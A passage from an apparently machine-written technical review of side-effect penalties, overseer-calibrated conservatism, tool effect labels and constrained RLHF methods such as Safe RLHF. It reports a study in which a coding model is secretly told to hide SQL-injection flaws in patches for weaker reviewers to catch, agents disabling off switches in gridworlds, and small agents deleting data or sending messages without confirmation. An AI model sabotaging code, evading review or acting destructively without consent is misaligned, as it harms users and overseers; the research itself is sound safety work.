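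An inaccurate simulator can still train a useful assistant. Pranav and colleagues' simulated users did not predict that real people would stop sooner with the better assistant, but the improvement still carried over to real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) directly examines how the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant's work with people. Neither REVOIR nor the Google assistant has yet been tested with real users.

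## Side-effect penalties, from gridworlds to tool-using agents

Even an assistant that asks good questions learns only about the things it asks about. Someone who wants a folder tidied will rarely mention that one file in it is the only copy, and the assistant may not ask. Side-effect penalties are meant to protect such unmentioned things without the assistant having to find out what they are.

### Two measures of disruption

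Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave these penalties a common form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline, meaning the state the world would otherwise be in, $d$ measures how far the real state has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The DeepMind team preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps across a room.

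An obvious choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is $\gamma_r^N$, averaged over chance, where $N$ is the number of steps on the best route. With $\gamma_r=0.99$ it is 1 for the current state, about 0.90 for a state ten steps away and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. But a penalty of $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$ reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking the rest. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

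$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Without discounting, breaking one vase in a room with two puts half of all states out of reach, those in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts three quarters out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage but flattens quickly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care about some states much more than others.

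Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured lost goals instead of lost states. They pictured designers who write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. A mistake in an early version does lasting harm only if the agent destroys something that the corrected version needs. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore gives the agent $k$ auxiliary rewards. For each one it uses the Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$, the most auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action $a$. In the simplified form that Turner used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent is trained on

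$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\Big(\big|Q_1(s,a)-Q_1(s,\varnothing)\big|+\dots+\big|Q_k(s,a)-Q_k(s,\varnothing)\big|\Big)$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. Suppose the cleaning robot has one auxiliary goal, whose value is 0.2 after the shortcut through the vase and 0.9 if the robot stands still. With $\lambda=2$ the penalty is 2 × |0.2 − 0.9| = 1.4. The shortcut earns a task reward of 1, so its total is −0.4 and standing still is better. With $\lambda=1$ the penalty falls to 0.7 and the robot breaks the vase.

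The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing. That total is 0.9 here, so the penalty rises to about 1.56. The division makes $\lambda$ independent of the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. It also limits how large $\lambda$ can usefully be in gridworlds where the episode ends at the goal. The agent can pursue no auxiliary goal after the episode ends, so the penalty for finishing is exactly $\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 will not finish a task worth 1 point.

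In one gridworld, five randomly chosen auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. For example, spilled paint interferes with every plan that needs a clean floor.

AUP also penalizes gains in ability. This matters when an agent has an off switch, because disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. An AUP agent leaves the switch alone without any model of the person, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which defers because it learns something from the person's decision. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a penalty on gains can also stop an agent from making changes people would welcome.

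### Choosing the baseline

Much of the difficulty with side-effect penalties was choosing a baseline to compare the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

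Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so the agent is penalized for the difference at every later step. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, where it will fall and break.

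AUP's remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a modified form of it. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase. But this comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose disabling an off switch lets an agent run indefinitely, and it could also disable the switch one step later. Waiting one step then barely reduces the auxiliary reward it can collect. With $\gamma=0.996$ and an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The agent therefore has to simulate several further steps of inaction, both after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the results.

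Inaction can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent whose actions are compared with that crash would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

Turner and colleagues tested the design choices in five gridworlds. An agent passed if it had the best possible outcome.

| Penalty | Don't push a crate into a corner | Don't bump into a person | Don't disable the off switch | Don't undo a rescue | Don't stop a pallet meant for someone |
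|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, 2018 settings | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, baseline of never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulated steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
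| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The table is better evidence about the choice of baseline than about the choice between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Krakovna and colleagues later found that, with the step-by-step baseline, both measures avoided interference, offsetting and the hundred-vases problem in three gridworlds.

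Both sets of results are also optimistic about how well the penalties would work in practice. The full AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the value with the best hidden score, but a real designer would not have that score.

### Larger worlds, and what the authors did next

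The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible outside a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* said in 2019 that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) criticized earlier work on the same grounds and ran its own experiments in SafeLife, whose levels have billions of states.

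Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State got AUP to work there by replacing the many random goals with one. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, then learned to reduce each view of the level to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on the task with the penalty switched on. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green patterns that the task reward ignores.

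| SafeLife task | Reward, against PPO with no penalty | Side effects, against PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

The size of the gain depends on the levels. In a separate sweep on the first task, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects. The team scored agents on their training levels. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, for every cell that differs from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on two of the tasks but earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, they usually earned none.

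Designers still had to set the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by trial and error. In SafeLife, a fivefold increase in the final $\lambda$ made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues had advised starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent did something useful. This protects against damage from the finished policy, but an AUP agent can still cause it while learning.

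Both authors soon moved on from penalties of this form. In 2020 Krakovna and others proposed judging an action by how it affects the agent's ability to carry out future tasks. Turner began studying why agents would want to keep their options open, and co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the gridworld and SafeLife experiments as work on that problem. An agent gains power when it gains the ability to pursue many goals, and AUP penalizes it for doing so.

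Some university researchers kept working on the original problem. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) observed in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* that a side effect can depend on a whole sequence of events rather than on any single step. Dragging a wet mop across a wooden floor once does no harm, but doing it twenty times ruins the wood. Their method is designed for labels that people give to complete episodes, such as "mild" or "severe". A recurrent network learns to predict the label, and a constrained MDP limits the share of episodes in each category.

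This is easier to specify than a numerical penalty, and it handles continuous states. It also gives up AUP's aim, since the network can detect only kinds of damage that have already happened and been labelled. In the experiments, Low and colleagues first trained a policy that ignored side effects, then labelled the episodes it produced.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP by replacing the auxiliary Q-values, which nobody can compute for a coding agent, with scores from overseers. An overseer can be any function that scores an action, such as a small language model asked whether a code change looks suspicious.

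1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of them is always a safe baseline $a_0$, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to someone else.
2. Each overseer $q_i$ scores every proposal.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

4. It observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and sets $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$.

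The designer chooses $\alpha$, the tolerable rate of harm. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.3, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03, so $\lambda$ has no net change when one action in ten is harmful.

That balance is the core of the proof. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the level above which the penalty always outweighs any advantage in utility, so that the system always falls back on $a_0$. The baseline causes no loss, so above $\bar\lambda$ the weight can only fall, and it never exceeds $\bar\lambda+\eta$. Since every harmful action pushes $\lambda$ up, the number of them in the first $T$ steps cannot run far ahead of the target:

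$$\frac{\ell_0+\dots+\ell_{T-1}}{T}\ \le\ \alpha+\frac1T\Big(1+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}\Big)$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.3, the rate after 300 steps can exceed the target by at most 11/300, or about 3.7 percentage points. The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary picks them. Starting $\lambda$ higher tightens the bound, which fits the older advice to begin cautiously, although Overman and Bayati started from 0 in their text-game experiments.

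The theorem assumes that the baseline never does harm, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline, and that someone reports the losses. A reporting delay of up to $D$ steps adds only $D/T$ to the bound. Poor overseers raise $\bar\lambda$ and slow convergence, but the system still keeps to its target by falling back on the baseline more often. Good overseers should allow more useful work at the same rate of harm.

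The main experiment used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with limits of 4, 8 and 12 turns, and the system valued patches by the number of turns spent on them. The shortest attempt was the baseline. In about half the cases, the experimenters secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw, such as an SQL injection, in the longest attempt. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each saw only four random files from the repository. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the calculated result of choosing randomly between the longest and shortest attempts, with the odds set to deploy the same share of flawed patches.

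| Target rate | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by a biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest attempt | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the longest attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The realised rates follow the targets closely, as the theorem predicts. The reviewers add much less, since at the same rate of harm the system solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than the coin would have. The result supports the controller, but it is weak evidence that weaker models can supervise a stronger one. A replication with GPT-5.4 agents gave a similar result, with a rate of 12.2% for a target of 10% even with a single reviewer.

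The controller does have an advantage when conditions change. Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged attempts from 20% to 80% for a hundred issues and then lowered it again. With a 5% target, their system deployed flawed patches in 6.1% of cases during those hundred issues. A majority vote of the reviewers, with a threshold that also adapted, deployed them in 18.2%.

Overseers seem to help more in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and a reward of 54.0. With a 15% target, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, well within the noise of the unconstrained score. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and the reward from 435 to 332. These games are a favorable setting, however, because the system already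 had a detector for the harm it was supposed to limit. A separate model flagged any violations in each available action, and the system used those flags both to choose its baseline and to measure its losses.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. Both agents harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, but the calibrated agent earned 70 points, against 62 for AUP with a fixed $\lambda$. In a winter run of 70 steps, the calibrated agent harmed 55 animals and AUP harmed 19, because the target let the calibrated agent move around more. They consider this the right trade-off, since harm per step was smaller in winter. The constrained-MDP policy that breaks a vase in one episode out of ten also uses up its allowance.

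Controlling an average is the wrong approach when a single event can be ruinous. If an agent has access to a company's only database, even a 1% rate of deletion is too high. Overman and Bayati say that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

### Tools that declare what they do

Unwanted changes became a practical problem once language models could send email, edit files and place orders. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), an October preprint from the Czech Technical University in Prague, treats this as a labelling problem. It introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool is labelled with one of four effects, and each effect has a rule.

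- *Pure* tools only compute something, such as the date of next Friday. The agent should not call them for a value it already knows.
- *Read* tools look at the state. The agent should not repeat a read unless something has changed it since.
- *Write* tools make a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting. The agent should read the current state first.
- *Destructive* tools make a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or spends money. The agent should propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it.

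A tool also declares whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. Cancelling an order twice does, but sending an email twice does not. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent confirmed every destructive call, repeated any write it should not have, or changed something it had not read. The check needs no human labels or second model as judge. On the standard test tasks, it counted 94 cases where Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted something or sent a message without confirming with the user.

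Kovalenko and Redchych then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on examples of correct behaviour. Qwen3-4B's task success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on new kinds of task with distracting extra tools, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. The habit of confirming transferred less well than these figures suggest. An adapter that never saw the declarations tied the habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it in the shop. Writing the effects into the tool descriptions helped only a little. Training on examples of bad behaviour as well as good brought no further improvement. No version learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request could refer to several.

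Kovalenko and Redchych cite Krakovna and colleagues as an earlier treatment of side effects, but their declarations come from type-and-effect systems, which compiler researchers developed in the 1980s to work out what a piece of code may read or change. *Calibrating Conservatism* instead starts from the AUP formula.

The two approaches judge harm differently. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because people have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained one message. A reachability penalty computed only from the mailbox would be very small. But a declaration is fixed for each tool, so moving a meeting counts as correctable whether the meeting is next month or in ten minutes, with the participants already on their way. AUP would treat the two cases differently if its values could be computed for an office.

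Others who measure the damage agents do have mostly used neither idea. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, lets an agent operate nine simulated apps, then checks the final database for changes the agent should not have made. This resembles a comparison with a baseline state, but task writers have to list the acceptable changes for each task, which is work that side-effect penalties were meant to remove. Kovalenko and Redchych also report results from two 2026 studies. In ClawsBench, where agents handle mock mail, calendars and documents, 7% to 33% of runs contained unsafe actions even with the full set of supporting instructions and tools. These rates depend on what each benchmark counts as unsafe, so they cannot be compared with the side-effect scores from SafeLife.

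The other study, by Li, concerns a more mundane failure, in which an agent sends a request, gets no reply, and sends it again. Frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Where Li tested idempotency keys, which let a server recognise and ignore duplicate requests, the repeat rate fell from 28% to 4%.

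Several groups have moved the safeguard out of the agent. Progent (2025) gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, a rule from computer security, and POLAR (2026) blocks calls that are hard to reverse. These safeguards resemble the runtime certificates that control engineers use for robots. The safeguards need accurate information about each tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. A 2026 census of 98,291 registered tools found that providers often supply these labels, but that they are too coarse for an agent to determine from them what a call will do.

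## Constrained reinforcement learning as Safe RLHF

Overman and Bayati's controller increases its penalty after harm and reduces it otherwise. Researchers had long used a similar approach, the Lagrangian method, to solve constrained MDPs, mostly for simulated robots. In October 2023 a group at Peking University used the Lagrangian method to train a language model and called this approach Safe RLHF.

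### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the limit on cost into a price. Let $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ be the average total reward and cost of a policy, and $d$ the limit. The agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves at the current price, and then the price rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

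On the grid with the vase, the long route earns 44 points and the short route is now worth $46-\lambda$. The robot always takes the short route when $\lambda$ is below 2 and never when it is above 2. At exactly 2 the routes are equally good, so the robot can take the short one in a tenth of episodes, as the limit of 0.1 allows. In practice $\lambda$ can oscillate around such a value without settling, and many guarantees cover only the average over all the policies from a training run. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to get a guarantee for the final policy.

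Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei combined the method with PPO in 2019, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym robots. Their algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, is still used for control problems, as in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026).

The Peking group came from safe reinforcement learning. Yaodong Yang, the last author of the Safe RLHF paper, had co-written the 2022 review of the field. In 2023 his group also released OmniSafe, a library of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, and Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Several of the same researchers returned to robots in 2025 with SafeVLA, which applies a constrained MDP to a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the same kind of model with a Lagrange multiplier.

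### Separate labels, separate models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, an answer that sets out a plan is more helpful, while one that refuses and explains the legal risks is less harmful. A rater who can give only one verdict has to weigh the two qualities privately. In *Safe RLHF*, raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where a safe answer poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime or self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers for harmlessness and, independently, for helpfulness.

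Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, a modest improvement over 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model with the same loss as InstructGPT's. The harmlessness rankings train a second network, the cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Comparisons alone would leave its zero undetermined, so its loss has two extra terms:

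$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair and $y_l$ the other one. The label $s$ is +1 for an answer the rater marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. Dai and colleagues interpret the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0.

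Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1. The ranking term of the loss is about 0.05, and the whole loss is about 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged but raises the whole loss to 4.07, because the harmless answer now has a cost of 4 and counts as harmful. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmless answers below zero and those of harmful answers above it. On test data, the cost models from the three training rounds gave 85% to 96% of answers a cost with the correct sign.

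### The objective and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. They considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le 0$$

In this formula $d$ is a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or lower. Writing $J_C$ for the left side of the constraint, the multiplier changes by

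$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Updating $\ln\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. If the recent average cost is 5, $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.05 and $\lambda$ becomes about 1.05. The policy update gives the reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the weights are equal at the start, and the cost has three quarters of the weight when $\lambda$ reaches 3. As in InstructGPT, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

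This version covers only single answers, as InstructGPT's training does, and drops much of the original MDP. It keeps the cost, the limit on that cost and the way of solving the problem.

### Three rounds of training

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Each round had four steps:

1. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.
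2. The model answered the prompts, and raters labelled the answers.
3. The team trained a new reward model and a new cost model.
4. The team trained the language model with the constrained objective.

The three resulting models are Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. On the team's evaluation prompts, raters marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human and GPT-4 judges also compared the models in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

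| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

A 364-point lead corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a 238-point lead to about 80%. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the team's own attacks, which it had kept out of training, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attacks.

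Dai and colleagues also trained models on $R-\nu C$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one quality to the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation. In theory, though, the best constrained policy is also optimal for some fixed weight, which is 2 in the vase example. The practical advantage of the multiplier is that training can search for that weight and change it as the policy changes, whereas seven widely spaced weights could easily miss it.

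### When safe answers offset harmful ones

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. Suppose it gives three answers with costs of −4, −1 and +4. The average is about −0.33, so the constraint holds and the multiplier falls, even though the third answer is harmful.

The vase constraint is less exposed to this problem because an intact vase has a cost of 0, which cannot offset the cost of a broken one. Learned costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Nine harmful answers with a cost of +1 each and one very safe answer with a cost of −9 also satisfy a limit of 0.

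Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, called this "safety compensation". They began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint made it no safer. Their method, RePO, ignores negative costs:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

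where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. For the three answers above, the average of $\max(C,0)$ is 1.33 instead of −0.33, so the penalty grows. In each training batch, safe answers count only towards helpfulness, and unsafe ones count towards both helpfulness and cost.

The table shows Peng and colleagues' results. SACPO is a rival method that uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) for safety and helpfulness in turn.

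| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
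| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B shows the compensation. Its average cost is far below zero, yet the cost model rates more than 9% of its answers as harmful. The GPT-4 column is stronger evidence for RePO's lead than the other two columns, which come from the same cost model RePO was trained against. GPT-4 and the cost model rated answers to mostly different prompts, so the gap between 96% and 72% does not measure how far RePO overfitted to its cost model.

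Peng and colleagues proved that their objective, with the multiplier $\lambda$ set to its worst-case value, is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most 0 for every answer. The theorem assumes exact optimisation, but the algorithm used in practice raises $\lambda$ in steps up to a cap, and 4% to 9% of the trained models' answers still had a positive cost.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also applies a rectified penalty, but to the average cost and with a fixed $\lambda$. It replaces the cost model with a classifier that scores answers between 0 and 1, so safe answers cannot receive large negative costs. If the average score is at most 0.1, no more than a fifth of the answers can score above 0.5.

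Under their theorem, the average exceeds its limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size a reward can have. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. If rewards can be as low as −10, the worst case requires twice that. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate $\lambda$ without estimating $R_{\max}$, so users cannot tell from the theorem how safe the trained models are. Human evaluators preferred those models' answers in about 60% of comparisons.

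### Testing a model before releasing it

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, and the estimate may be wrong. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, dealt with this using the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and others had published in 2019. A Seldonian algorithm must keep the probability of returning an unsafe result below a number $\delta$ that the user chooses, and it may return nothing. Their version, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

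1. Divide the prompts into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the model on the first part under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. Let the model answer the $m$ test prompts, and calculate an upper bound on its average cost from the sample mean $\bar C$ and the sample standard deviation $s$:

$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

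4. Release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large test set. If the test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 12, the bound with 4,000 prompts is −0.26, so the model passes a limit of 0. With 400 prompts the bound is +0.27, so the algorithm returns nothing.

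Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials of HC-RLHF with Qwen2-1.5B at $\delta=0.1$ and never got an unsafe model. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have no failures in only 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. With Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

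The guarantee covers the average cost, so it still allows compensation. Chittepu and colleagues also dropped the two terms that fix the cost model's zero and trained it on comparisons alone, which makes the zero arbitrary for each prompt. The statistical test is sound, but a limit of 0 on such scores does not correspond to any particular level of harm.

### Constraints without reinforcement learning

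Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, so other researchers kept the constraint and looked for a less demanding way to meet it. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adapted DPO. For a given $\lambda$, its method, C-DPO, scores the answers in an existing dataset by $R-\lambda C$, generates new preferences from the scores, and runs DPO on them. It then raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to the average cost of the resulting model's answers.

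Liu and colleagues proved that this finds the constrained optimum if the new dataset is large enough and the preference model fits it perfectly. In their experiments, plain DPO had an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45, well above the limit of 0. C-DPO with $\lambda=0.4$ had a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58. Beaver-v1 had a much lower cost, −11.64, but a reward of only 0.39. The comparison with Beaver-v1 somewhat favours C-DPO, which started from the newer Llama 2.

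The spread of the scores is more worrying than the averages. C-DPO's costs were −0.58 ± 16.70. If they are distributed roughly symmetrically around their average, the cost model rates nearly half of the answers as harmful, even though C-DPO meets its constraint.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) moved the constraint from training to decoding, when the model produces its answer. Its method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first writes several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts. The average cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit. In use, the system generates $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$.

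For Llama-3.2-3B the calibrated $\lambda$ was 0.6. If one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2, subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward gives scores of 0.6 and 2.2. The system therefore returns the second, safer answer. With $\lambda=0$ it would return the harmful one.

The guarantee applies to the average cost, and only when the method chooses among complete answers. For methods that steer each token, Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a heuristic. They also proved an upper bound on the error in the estimated $\lambda$, but it is far too loose for practical use. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda \le 2$, one term of the bound falls below 1 only with about 7 billion answers per prompt.

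On 1,024 test prompts, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that do not change the model's weights, but Safe RLHF did better. GPT-4o-mini's judgments differed little between values of $\lambda$. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver reward and cost models. A judge whose ratings of the two qualities are so closely correlated cannot measure a trade-off between them well, which is a reason for caution about the other comparisons that relied on GPT-4.

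### What a learned cost can guarantee

All these guarantees concern the score $C$, whereas users care about actual harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test answers correctly. Suppose it makes mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless answers, and a developer keeps only the Alpaca-7B answers with a cost below zero. Of every 100 answers, 53 are harmful. The filter keeps about 7.5 of these and about 40 of the 47 harmless ones. About 16% of the answers that satisfy the constraint are then harmful.

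Beaver-v3's rate was 2.45%, so training can do much better than this filter, perhaps because both people and the cost model can easily classify a refusal as safe. Strong optimisation can also do worse than the filter, because it favours answers whose cost the model underestimates, as with any other proxy.

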